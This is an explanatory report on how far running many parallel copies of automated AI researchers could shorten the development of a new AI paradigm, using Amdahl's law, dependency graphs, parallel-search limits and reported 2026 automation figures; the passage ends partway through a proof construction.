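# Serial depth and parallel breadth in automated AI research: how far many copies can shorten the making of a new paradigm

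## Paradigms, automated researchers and dependent steps

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of human AI researchers: choosing problems, designing experiments, writing and running code, and interpreting the results. An AI system that does this work without step-by-step direction is an automated researcher. In late 2026 such systems exist only in part, but several companies are building them. Unlike human researchers, they are programs, so a company with enough chips can run a great many at once.

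Suppose a company runs 200,000 copies of a good automated researcher. Human researchers took about half a century to develop deep learning, the framework for most current AI research, counting from the first trainable artificial neurons in the late 1950s to the 2012 image-recognition results that won over much of the field. Would the company develop the next framework within weeks, or would it need years or even decades?

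How much automated researchers could shorten the half century depends on why it took so long. Good ideas may have gone untried because there were too few people, in which case 200,000 copies could clear the backlog fast. But if each advance had to wait for the one before it, most of the copies would sit idle or repeat each other's work.

### What counts as a paradigm

In this report, a paradigm is a shared framework of concepts, methods and standard problems within which a field works. This use of the word comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared in 1962. Kuhn observed that scientists in a settled field seldom argue about foundations. They share concepts, a few admired solutions that students learn to imitate, and a stock of problems that everyone agrees are worth solving. Kuhn called work on those problems normal science.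 Occasionally, results that don't fit the framework pile up until people lose confidence in it and a rival replaces it, often with different problems and different standards for a good answer. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely, and Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic critic, counted 21 senses of it.

Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data, is a paradigm by this definition. Most of what AI researchers do is normal science inside it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts both kinds of progress as "software". The term covers everything from overarching ideas, such as the principle behind deep learning, to details such as a network's architecture, its training algorithm, efficiency tweaks, and the settings that researchers fix before training.

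Improvements in the details have produced large gains within deep learning. Forethought cites an OpenAI finding that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A company could therefore speed up AI progress enormously, by the usual measures, without getting any closer to a new paradigm. There is also little reason to assume that a new paradigm would improve at the same rates as the old one. Forethought looks at algorithms in general over several decades for a hint of what might follow a shift to a very different type of AI. On problems with very large datasets, close to half of the families of algorithms had hardly become more efficient, while about a quarter had doubled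 their efficiency in under a year on average.

The line between a new paradigm and a smaller advance is not sharp. Replacing hand-written rules with systems that learn from data was clearly a change of paradigm, and a better training algorithm clearly is not. Large language models are harder to classify, because they are deep networks trained by the same basic method, but they gave the field new standard problems and made some old ones irrelevant. A rough test is whether researchers trained in the old framework would have to relearn what the problems are. People in the industry often use "paradigm" for much smaller changes, and a forecast of "a new paradigm every month" may refer only to those.

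Maturation, the period between a paradigm's first working demonstration and its wide and reliable use, can take longer than the discovery. Even if the demonstration takes only weeks, the mature paradigm could take years.

### Steps that wait for other steps

A kitchen refit has most of the relevant structure, because some steps must wait for others while some can happen at the same time. A fitter strips out the old kitchen (one day). A plumber then moves the pipes (three days) while an electrician runs new cables (two days). When both have finished, a plasterer covers the walls (one day), the plaster dries (five days), and then the fitter hangs the cabinets (two days). Somebody else can paint the cabinet doors in the garage in the meantime.

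Plastering the kitchen is a dependent step because it cannot usefully begin until the pipes and cables are in. In research, a dependent step is work that cannot usefully begin until an earlier piece of work has produced its result. A dependency graph is a diagram with an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result. Serial depth is the number of steps in the graph's longest chain of dependent steps. For the kitchen it is five: strip-out, pipes, plaster, drying and cabinets. The chain through the cables also has five steps, but it takes eleven days, while the chain through the pipes takes twelve. The slower chain is the critical path, which sets the shortest possible total time. If each job is work for one person, a crew of any size needs at least twelve days. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit for computer programs.

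Parallel breadth is the amount of work that can usefully go on at once. In the kitchen example, it is at most three jobs, when the plumber, the electrician and the painter are all working, and much of the time it is one or none.

Unlike in building work, nobody in research knows in advance which steps are needed and how they depend on each other. Researchers often learn what the next step is only from the result of the last one, and sometimes they discover that they could have skipped a step everyone thought necessary. Much research therefore proceeds in rounds, with a team running a batch of trials together and reading the results before choosing the next batch. A larger team can run more trials in each round but does not necessarily need fewer rounds.

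The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI makes the same point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), using the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. Adding any number of today's engineers, with today's tools, would not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test possible improvements, probably several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would ease this limit by letting them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first. Trammell applies the term "serial depth" to AI experiments in particular. Some computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but shortening any one run takes a technical advance such as faster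 chips.

### More copies, faster copies, better copies

Automation can add research in different ways, and these have different effects on the kitchen refit. With a hundred extra workers, the refit still takes twelve days. If the original crew works twice as fast, the seven days of labour on the critical path shrink to three and a half, but the plaster still needs five days to dry, so the job takes eight and a half. A more skilled fitter might know about ready-finished wall panels, which go up in a day and need no drying. The job would then take seven days without anyone working faster.

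For automated researchers, the counterparts are more copies, faster copies and better copies. Copies are instances of the same automated researcher running at the same time. A faster copy has greater serial speed, meaning it finishes a single chain of thought or work sooner. A better copy has better judgment about which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, so it may reach the goal in fewer steps.

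The dispute is mainly about how much running more copies would help. Few people doubt that good judgment saves steps, or that a faster thinker finishes a chain of thinking sooner, though the experiments it waits for may not speed up. Forethought argues that shortly after AI can automate all of AI research and development, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today, and that this will make progress much faster. It treats limited computing power and months-long training runs as real obstacles, but sees plausible ways around them.

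Trammell also expects a great acceleration in many fields, but disputes how much of it can come from adding researchers alone. A factory with twice the inputs can at least make the same goods twice, whereas two research teams may make the same discovery, which is worth little more than making it once. Growth economists often summarise such losses in a parallelisation exponent, written λ and at most 1. When the number of researchers is multiplied by *n*, research output rises by a factor of *n*<sup>λ</sup>. With λ at 0.5, the 200,000 copies would produce about 450 times the output of one. Trammell's own proposal adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at any moment.

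Copies of a model start with identical weights, the numbers set by training, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education, which should make them easier to coordinate than people. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics may have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than it would have with a hundred Einsteins. Further work on training may make copies more varied, but that gain would come from improving the copies rather than running more of the present ones.

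### Where automation stands in late 2026

OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use AI agents. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

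The second, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

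These success rates cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, so a researcher who delegated only easy jobs would see a very high rate. OpenAI cautioned that the kind of work they chose may have changed between March and October, in which case part of the rise comes from people learning what to delegate.

Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development work its model Claude leads. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's September estimate, which put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude itself produced. Comparing the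 26% with OpenAI's 46% doesn't show which company is ahead, because OpenAI's figure is a share of attempts at delegated tasks of a certain length, not of the company's research and development work.

Neither number measures the discovery of paradigms. Both could reach 100% in a company whose agents did all of its normal science and never questioned the framework. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly objects to "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

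In the September report, people set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. According to The Rundown AI's account of the November report, OpenAI staff credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. The pretraining insights count as ideas and not just labour, though they appear to be improvements within deep learning.

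*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives an outside estimate of the effect on speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimate of 1.9 is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

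That is a substantial acceleration, if it holds up, and people were still in charge of the work. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet achieve anything of great significance entirely by itself in the parts of model training that matter most, though researchers saw "signs of life". We can't estimate how much an extra copy adds by comparing the 1.9 with the number of agents at work, because the published agent-workdays are OpenAI's and the speed-up is Anthropic's, and better models contributed to the speed-up as well as more copies.

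Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws on internal data about how far the company has delegated AI development to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one of the results, from a test that comes closer to measuring individual steps in a chain of research. At difficult junctures in real research sessions, Claude and a human researcher each picked the next step. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase is progress towards copies that might take fewer wrong turns. The test did not measure how many such junctures lie between deep learning and the next paradigm, or how many of them a large team could work on at once.

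## Amdahl's law and the longest chain of dependent steps

The kitchen refit took at least twelve days, however large the crew was. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that computers faced a similar limit, though many people expected the next big gains in speed to come from joining several processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in routine use were for managing data, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. This housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so additional processors could not share it. Designers of a special-purpose machine might halve it, but Amdahl thought it very unlikely that they could cut it to a third. Even if the rest of the work took no time, such a machine would run only five to seven times as fast as one that did everything in sequence. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing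 speeds up by nearly as much.

The 1967 paper contains no equations, but the formula now known as Amdahl's law follows directly from its argument. Suppose a job takes one processor one unit of time, and a share *s* of that time goes on work that processors cannot divide among themselves. With *N* processors the serial share still takes *s*, while the rest takes (1 − *s*)/*N*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

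speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If the serial fraction *s* is 10%, ten processors give a speed-up of 5.3 and a hundred give 9.2, but the speed-up stays below 10 however many processors are added. In general, the limit is 1/*s*.

Two decades later, Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported speed-ups that seemed to refute the law. A machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations with serial shares between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for those figures, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021.

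The difference arises because engineers usually use a bigger machine to run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, rather than to run the old one faster. Processors can share nearly all the extra work, while loading the program and other serial tasks take the same time as before. Let *s*′ be the share of the parallel machine's running time spent on serial work. A single processor would need *s*′ + (1 − *s*′)*N* times as long to do the same enlarged job, a ratio that Gustafson called the scaled speed-up. With *s*′ at 10% and 1,000 processors, the ratio is about 900.

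Amdahl's formula applies when the job stays the same, and Gustafson's when the job grows with the number of processors. A company with 200,000 automated researchers could enlarge its job by pursuing hundreds of projects it would otherwise have dropped, and it would get much more research done each year. But the time needed to reach one particular result, such as the next paradigm, depends on one particular job, so Amdahl's formula is more relevant there.

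### Total work and the longest chain

Amdahl's formula divides work into a serial part and a part that any number of workers can share. Research is more complicated, since one step may have to wait for a result while fifty unrelated steps go ahead. A dependency graph represents this with two quantities, the total work *W*, in person-months, and the time *D*, in months, needed to complete the critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps. For simplicity, we assume that one person does each step.

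*P* workers can do at most *P* person-months of work in a month, so a project that requires *W* person-months takes at least *W*/*P* months. It also takes at least *D* months, the total length of the steps on the critical path, because those steps cannot overlap. The project therefore takes at least the larger of *W*/*P* and *D* months.

The project's length also has a maximum, as long as nobody is idle while a step is ready to start. Lecture slides from Stony Brook University give a short proof, which works for a project divided into one-month steps. All *P* workers can be busy for at most *W*/*P* months before the work runs out. In any other month somebody is idle, so every ready step must already have a worker on it. The longest remaining chain therefore gets a month shorter, which can happen at most *D* times. So the project takes at most *W*/*P* + *D* months.

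Take a project with 1,000 person-months of work and a critical path of 40 months.

| Workers | Shortest possible time | Longest time, if nobody idles needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 months | 140 months |
| 100 | 40 months | 50 months |
| 10,000 | 40 months | just over 40 months |
| 10, each ten times faster | 10 months | 14 months |
| 10,000, each ten times faster | 4 months | just over 4 months |

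The speed-up over a single worker cannot exceed *W*/*D*, which is 25 here. Going from a hundred workers to ten thousand saves at most ten months. Making each worker faster has a much larger effect. A hundred ordinary workers and ten workers who are each ten times faster can do the same amount of work in a month, but the hundred need at least 40 months and the ten need at most 14. This assumes that the 40 months on the critical path are all labour, with no time spent waiting for something like plaster to dry.

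The upper limit goes back to *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966), which showed that whenever a processor is idle, some other processor must be working on a task in a single chain of dependent tasks. *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (Brent, 1974) gave a slightly tighter limit of *D* + (*W* − *D*)/*P*, which lowers the 140 months to 136. Amdahl's formula gives the same number if we set *s* to *D*/*W*, or 4% in this example, so it describes the worst case, in which nobody else can work while someone is working on the critical path.

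Graham also found that extra workers can make a project slower. In his model, each free worker takes the first ready job on a fixed list and finishes it before taking another. Adding workers changes when each one is free, which can delay the start of a long job that others depend on. Going from ten workers to twenty can make a project take up to 45% longer. A better list can always prevent this slowdown, and for a given number of workers even the worst list takes less than twice as long as the best. So if a company already knew every step it needed, better scheduling could at most halve the time. Better judgment could save more than that only by changing which steps are in the graph.

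### Tasks AI cannot do and steps that must wait

People apply Amdahl's law to AI in two ways. Often *s* is the share of the work that AI cannot do or does not speed up. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* uses the law this way. Legal agreements between universities, approvals to use protected genomic data, recruitment, visas and peer review can take months or years, and AI currently improves almost none of them. This kind of limit loosens as AI takes over more of the work.

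The other use concerns the steps that must wait for earlier ones even if AI does everything. Here *s* is *D*/*W*, and automation does not change it. If ten thousand automated researchers replaced ten thousand people of the same speed and skill on the example project, the project would still take 40 months.

These uses became part of a debate about AI 2027, a detailed 2025 forecast of how AI might progress to superintelligence. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long humans alone, with no increase in computing power, would need to get from one milestone to the next. Its median estimate is 19 years from a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply, to an AI that is vastly better than any human at AI research. Getting from there to a system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task would take a median of another 95 years,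 with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. But the forecasters expected AI to multiply the pace of research by 25 at the first milestone, 250 at the second and 2,000 at the third, so their median dates for the first and third are only nine months apart.

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) objects that such multipliers are possible only if no substantial part of the work stays slow. AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these tasks will be harder for AI than others. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the work that AI does not accelerate can make up at most one part in 2,000 of the original total, or one hour in a working year of 2,000 hours.

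The forecasters had partly anticipated this. They pointed out that if researchers spend half their time implementing experiments, and AI doesn't speed up implementation, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Amdahl's formula doesn't allow for that because it assumes a fixed list of tasks. Newman replied that the argument works if progress is the product of implementation and choice, but real AI research involves many different activities, and good choices will not make up for every slow activity. This seems right, within limits. A twofold gain from better choices is much more plausible than a 2,000-fold gain.

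Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied, more basically, that the milestones already include the hardest task. To count as a superhuman AI researcher, a system has to beat human researchers at everything their work involves, including any task that would otherwise hold it back. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this reading and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. Newman's doubt shifted to how long the milestone would take to reach, since a system that broadly capable may take longer to build, and people will have to build it without a superhuman AI researcher's help.

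Greenblatt's reply rules out tasks that AI cannot do by defining the AI as better than people at every task. It doesn't address steps that must wait for earlier ones, since even such an AI can't interpret a result before the result exists.

Another exchange under Newman's post shows why it matters which limit people have in mind. Newman imagined that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and that AI gives little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. A reply suggested that automated researchers might be 30 times faster than people as well as 30 times more numerous. Even if they were no better than people at those ten activities and extra copies didn't help, they would finish them in a thirtieth of the time. Serial speed alone would therefore raise the maximum speedup from 100 to 3,000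 times.

The same is true of a thought experiment about pure mathematics, which needs little computing power. A commenter imagined copying the thousand best mathematicians a billion times each and running all the copies at 1,000 times human speed, and expected progress to be more than 1,000 times faster. That is plausible, but speeding up the original thousand without copying them would already make progress 1,000 times faster, so the example doesn't show how much the billion copies would add.

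Another commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could shorten forecasts, because human researchers may be slowed by one activity that they are especially bad at and AI would be good at. If 199 activities took people a year each and one took a hundred years, an AI system that was half as good at the ordinary activities but a hundred times better at the slow one could finish in two years. The reply was that AI research has no such activity, or at least that nobody had named it. Those who expect fast progress can likewise ask the other side to name the serial task that would hold back many copies.

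But a chain can be long even if no task in it is slow or unusual. In the example project, the critical path could be forty routine month-long experiments, each designed around the result of the one before. A list of the project's activities would include "run experiments", which sounds like work that many people can do at once. Whether they can depends on which experiments need the results of others, and the list wouldn't show that.

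### Would toy graphs settle anything?

A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) proposed building some dependency graphs, a natural step because so much depends on the ratio of total work to the longest chain. The post compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing. An ordinary one has 4,000 researchers and engineers for a year, and a slow one has 800 weaker ones for a week. An automated one has 200,000 world-class ones for fifty years, which represents copies that work for one year at fifty times human speed. Greenblatt argues that anyone who thinks the slow company would achieve far less than the ordinary one should expect the automated company to achieve far more. His best guess for the automated company's speed-up is about 20 times.

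The commenter thought that much of the disagreement came from conflicting intuitions about the shape of the graph. People who picture it as deep and narrow expect almost no speed-up, while those who think it is wide, and that a company able to pay for the computing can get around any slow step, expect roughly a fivefold one. Toy graphs might at least show how the speed-up changes with the ratio of width to depth.

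A reply doubted that they would add much to the existing evidence on how parallel AI research already is and what economists usually find about adding researchers. It had already used a parallelisation exponent of 0.4, among the harshest its writer had heard of, which makes fifty times as many workers equivalent to about five times the speed.

The ratio in a toy graph depends entirely on the numbers its builder invented, and nobody has measured *W* or *D* for a paradigm. But the arithmetic helps in judging evidence from current practice. With ten workers on the example project, everyone would be busy more than 70% of the time. A manager would correctly conclude that the work divides well among ten people, and would see little sign that the speed-up can't exceed 25-fold. Similarly, thousands of AI researchers may be fully occupied today, but that doesn't show whether 200,000 would be. Better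 evidence would be how often people or agents now wait for somebody else's result, and whether the waiting grows as a company adds more of them. Even that would mainly describe work within deep learning, and the work needed to reach its successor may have a very different pattern of dependencies.

### When researchers can redraw the graph

A more serious weakness of the comparison with computer programs is that a program's dependency graph is usually fixed before the program runs, whereas researchers work theirs out as they go and may find another route to the same goal. The 40-month minimum applies only to one plan, and a different plan could have a shorter chain.

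Even in computing, people can sometimes shorten the longest chain of dependent steps by reorganizing the calculation. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 dependent steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on takes ten rounds. Brent proved a more general result for arithmetic expressions, including deeply nested ones in which each calculation seems to need the answer to the one inside it. With enough processors, an expression containing 1,024 different quantities takes at most about 40 steps, though the total number of operations may grow about tenfold. The processors can calculate how the outer part of the expression depends on the inner part before the inner part's value is known, so only a few operations remain once that value is available.

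Researchers can similarly prepare for several possible results of an experiment while it is still running. But Brent's method relies on the laws of algebra, which guarantee that four coefficients can describe the effect of any unknown value on the rest of the expression. Research has no such guarantee, because an unexpected result may suggest an experiment that nobody had thought to prepare.

Still, the best argument for large numbers of copies is probably that they could do extra work in exchange for a shorter chain. Suppose the example project had an alternative route with five times as much work, 5,000 person-months, but a critical path of only ten months. This route would be a bad choice for ten workers, who would need at least 500 months. Ten thousand workers would finish in just over ten months, compared with 40 on the original route. Human organisations have probably rarely looked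 for routes like this, because they could never have hired enough people to use them.

Current research methods may well reflect what was scarce when people developed them. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argued that the imaginary slow company would struggle if it had only a week to work in today's field, because the largest training runs take longer than that. If the whole field had always worked under the same constraints, training runs would be far more parallel and might finish in a day, and companies would have automated much of what people now do by hand. The commenter still expected such a world to progress more slowly than ours, but found it very hard to guess how much more slowly.

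In the discussion of Newman's post, another commenter compared aeroplanes with birds. Evolution needs millions of years to produce a new kind of flying animal, but people built much heavier flying machines in a tiny fraction of that time by ruling out any technique that takes a million years and finding another that worked. The commenter suggested that automated researchers could likewise avoid anything that needs months of experiments, perhaps by training very small models very quickly and then doing one or two large training runs at the end. The reply was that AI systems at the time were nowhere near good enough at planning to work around their own weaknesses, and that lessons from small models might improve some aspects of large ones but not others.

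The example shows that a long chain can come from the method rather than the goal, but not that a shorter route exists in any given case or that anyone would find it quickly. Amdahl described a similar uncertainty in 1967 about the bottlenecks of single processors. He wrote that designers had overcome every earlier bottleneck, but that it was always difficult to foresee how they would deal with the next, since one that was easy to remove would already be gone.

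The upper limit of *W*/*P* + *D* is also less reliable in research. It holds only if idle workers can see which steps are ready and which ones the project needs, and researchers often can't. They may spend six months on an approach before they learn that it fails, and only then have a reason to try the one that works. A diagram of how the discovery was made omits the failed approach, even though the discovery had to wait for it. A research project can therefore take much longer than the limit calculated from the diagram, even with plenty of workers to spare.

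## Trying many paths at once instead of one after another

A company with idle copies can start all its approaches at once and keep whichever works, instead of waiting for one to fail before it starts the next. Copies can also begin later stages of a project before anyone knows how the earlier ones turned out, which saves whole rounds. But the number of copies this takes rises very steeply.

Suppose a discovery has 12 stages with 10 options at each, and only one option at each stage works. A team can test an option for the second stage only in combination with the right option for the first, and so on. If it works through one stage at a time, it needs 12 rounds and 120 trials. Trying every pair of options for two stages at a time takes only 6 rounds but 600 trials, 100 in each round.

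| Stages per round | Rounds | Trials per round | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| 2 | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| 4 | 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 12 | 1 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |

If each copy runs one trial per round, *N* copies can cover log<sub>10</sub> *N* of these stages in a round. For *D* stages with *b* options at each,

rounds ≈ *D* × log *b* / log *N*

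so the speed-up grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. One researcher might need the time of 120 trials. Ten copies need the time of 12 and a hundred need 6, but halving the time again takes 10,000. A company with 200,000 copies would still need three rounds, and it would have to find another 800,000 copies to get down to two.

For one simple kind of search, this logarithm is a proven limit. To find an entry in a sorted list, a processor can check the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat. With *p* processors, a machine can check *p* entries at once and keep only the gap that contains the target. *On Parallel Searching* (Snir, 1985) showed that this speeds up the search only by a factor of log<sub>2</sub>(*p* + 1), and that no method based on such checks does better in the worst case. In a list of about a million entries, one processor needs 20 steps and 1,023 processors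 need two. This gain depends on all the processors learning the result of each round immediately. If only one processor at a time can read a given memory cell, sharing the results takes so long that the gain practically disappears. Copies of an AI model can all read the same log, so they are closer to the case where results are shared immediately.

The staged example assumes that a team can set up a trial for the second stage without seeing the result of the first. This is realistic when the stages are settings for a training run, which researchers can list in advance, but not when people think of the next options only after a surprising result. The example also assumes that a trial covering several stages takes no longer than a trial covering one. If each stage continues training the model from the previous stage, a two-stage trial takes twice as long, so six rounds of two-stage trials take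 as long as twelve rounds of one-stage trials.

Copies help much more if the stages don't depend on each other, because the team could then test them all at once, and 120 copies would finish in one round. Copies also help more if a trial shows no sign of success until all 12 choices are right. The team would then face 10<sup>12</sup> combinations, and a thousand copies would get through them a thousand times as fast as one. The logarithm applies between these two cases, where each result makes the next choice much easier.

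Trammell considers the extreme case of a company that runs every possible experiment at once and picks the best result. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible settings. Storing all these models with today's technology would take a cube so large that light would need more than 10<sup>1 trillion</sup> years to cross it. An exhaustive search is therefore impossible, but it is also unnecessary, since training finds good settings after visiting a tiny fraction of them. A list of possible training methods could be far shorter and still be too long to test. If a trial takes a day, 200,000 copies would need about 13,700 years to try all 10<sup>12</sup> combinations in the staged example.

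### Many attempts at the same problem

Copies can also each attempt the whole problem separately, and the company keeps the best result. Suppose the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution. On average, the best of 1,000 independent attempts lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.86. The extra 999,000 attempts add only 1.6 standard deviations. This gain would hardly matter if each standard deviation made a result 10% better, but if each made it ten times as valuable, the best of the million would typically be worth about 40 times as much as the best of the thousand.

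Making many attempts at once is most useful when success depends on luck. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 5,000 have a better than 99% chance. It is also useful when there are several routes to try. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) discusses when a huge investment could speed up an ambitious research programme. It argues that having several candidate solutions to a bottleneck makes progress less vulnerable to any one failure and lets a project use large resources more efficiently.

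Identical copies gain less from parallel attempts than independent researchers do, because the copies' attempts are correlated. Suppose three quarters of the variance in quality (the square of the standard deviation) comes from something all the copies share, such as a blind spot left by training. The expected gain from picking the best attempt then falls by half. The best attempt from a million such copies would be expected to land about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, slightly below the best from a hundred independent researchers. More copies also won't help if the blind spot hides the only approach that works.

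Trying many paths at once also requires a way to recognise the best attempt. A proof checker can do this for mathematics in moments, but the merits of a new training method may not be clear until after a long training run.

Aggarwal and Welleck found in *L1* (2025) that language models almost always did worse with a majority vote among several answers than with longer reasoning that used the same total number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Voting still improved results by more than 10% in some cases. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested models on long tasks carried out over many turns, voting improved the results of Google's Gemma 3 only marginally, far less than step-by-step reasoning did. Voting has been highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, however.

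These comparisons probably understate what copies can do for research. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it discards a rare correct answer that a proof checker would identify. The experiments also hold total computing constant, while a company in a hurry cares more about elapsed time. Ten short attempts run in parallel use as much computing as one attempt ten times as long, but finish in a tenth of the time.

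For some problems, though, a single long chain of reasoning can accomplish as much as exponentially many short ones. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Let Me Think!* with reasoning problems they constructed about which points in a network are connected.

### Problems with no known short route

Complexity theory, the study of the resources that computations need, describes such problems in general terms. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the size of the input. The class NC contains those that many processors working together can solve in far fewer steps, a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*. The number of processors must grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

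Sorting is in NC because a machine with *n*<sup>2</sup> processors can compare every pair of items at once, count how many others each item is larger than, and use those counts to order the list, all in about log *n* steps. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, call a problem inherently sequential if it is in P but not in NC.

The main candidates for inherently sequential problems are the P-complete problems. A fast parallel method for any one of them would yield a fast parallel method for every problem in P. The standard example is working out a circuit's output from its wiring diagram and inputs. Each logic gate needs the outputs of the gates that feed it, so the wiring diagram is a dependency graph, and the obvious method takes as long as its longest chain. Researchers have looked hard for a general shortcut without finding one, but they haven't proved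 that none exists. Greenlaw and colleagues knew of no problem that was provably inherently sequential.

Some general methods do shorten the chain, but they need enormous computing resources. One of them cuts a computation of *T* steps to about √*T*. The machine first works out, in parallel, what the program would do over the next √*T* steps from every state it might be in, then looks up the answers one after another. This is like trying several stages together in the staged example. The number of processors grows faster than 2<sup>√*T*</sup>, which has 302 digits when *T* is a million.

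In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning. They conjecture that predicting the motion of many colliding bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial, so more parallel computing can't make up for too little serial computing. A program could guess a whole sequence of events and check every step at once, but the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Liu and colleagues assume, as most theorists do, that some problems in P have no fast parallel solution.

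Theorists' expectations can be wrong, and a problem can have a fast parallel solution that nobody finds for decades. In June 2026 five researchers posted a proof that bipartite matching, the problem of pairing off two groups when only some pairs are acceptable, is in NC (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). The question had been open since the 1980s, although a fast parallel method that used random choices already existed. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain searches must take. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) treated this as only mild evidence against P ≠ NP, the field's most famous conjecture, and lowered an estimate of its probability from 97% to 95%.

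### A proved limit on rounds

Another group of results needs no unproved assumption, because they assume a limit on what a team can learn in each round, however much it computes between rounds. The team must find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function *f* of *d* variables within distance 1 of the centre. In each trial, it picks a point and learns the height and slope there. It can run many trials at once in each round, as long as the number stays below some fixed power of *d*.

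Arkadi Nemirovski showed in 1994 how to build a function on which the batches hardly help. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, explain the construction and strengthen the result. Pick *N* directions at random, all at right angles to each other, and keep them secret. Call them *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>*N*</sub>, and let the height at a point *x* be the largest of the *N* numbers

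*v*<sub>*i*</sub>·*x* − *iγ*

where *v*<sub>*i*</sub>·*x* measures how far *x* lies in direction *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *γ* is a small positive number. The slope at *x* reveals only the direction that gives the largest number.

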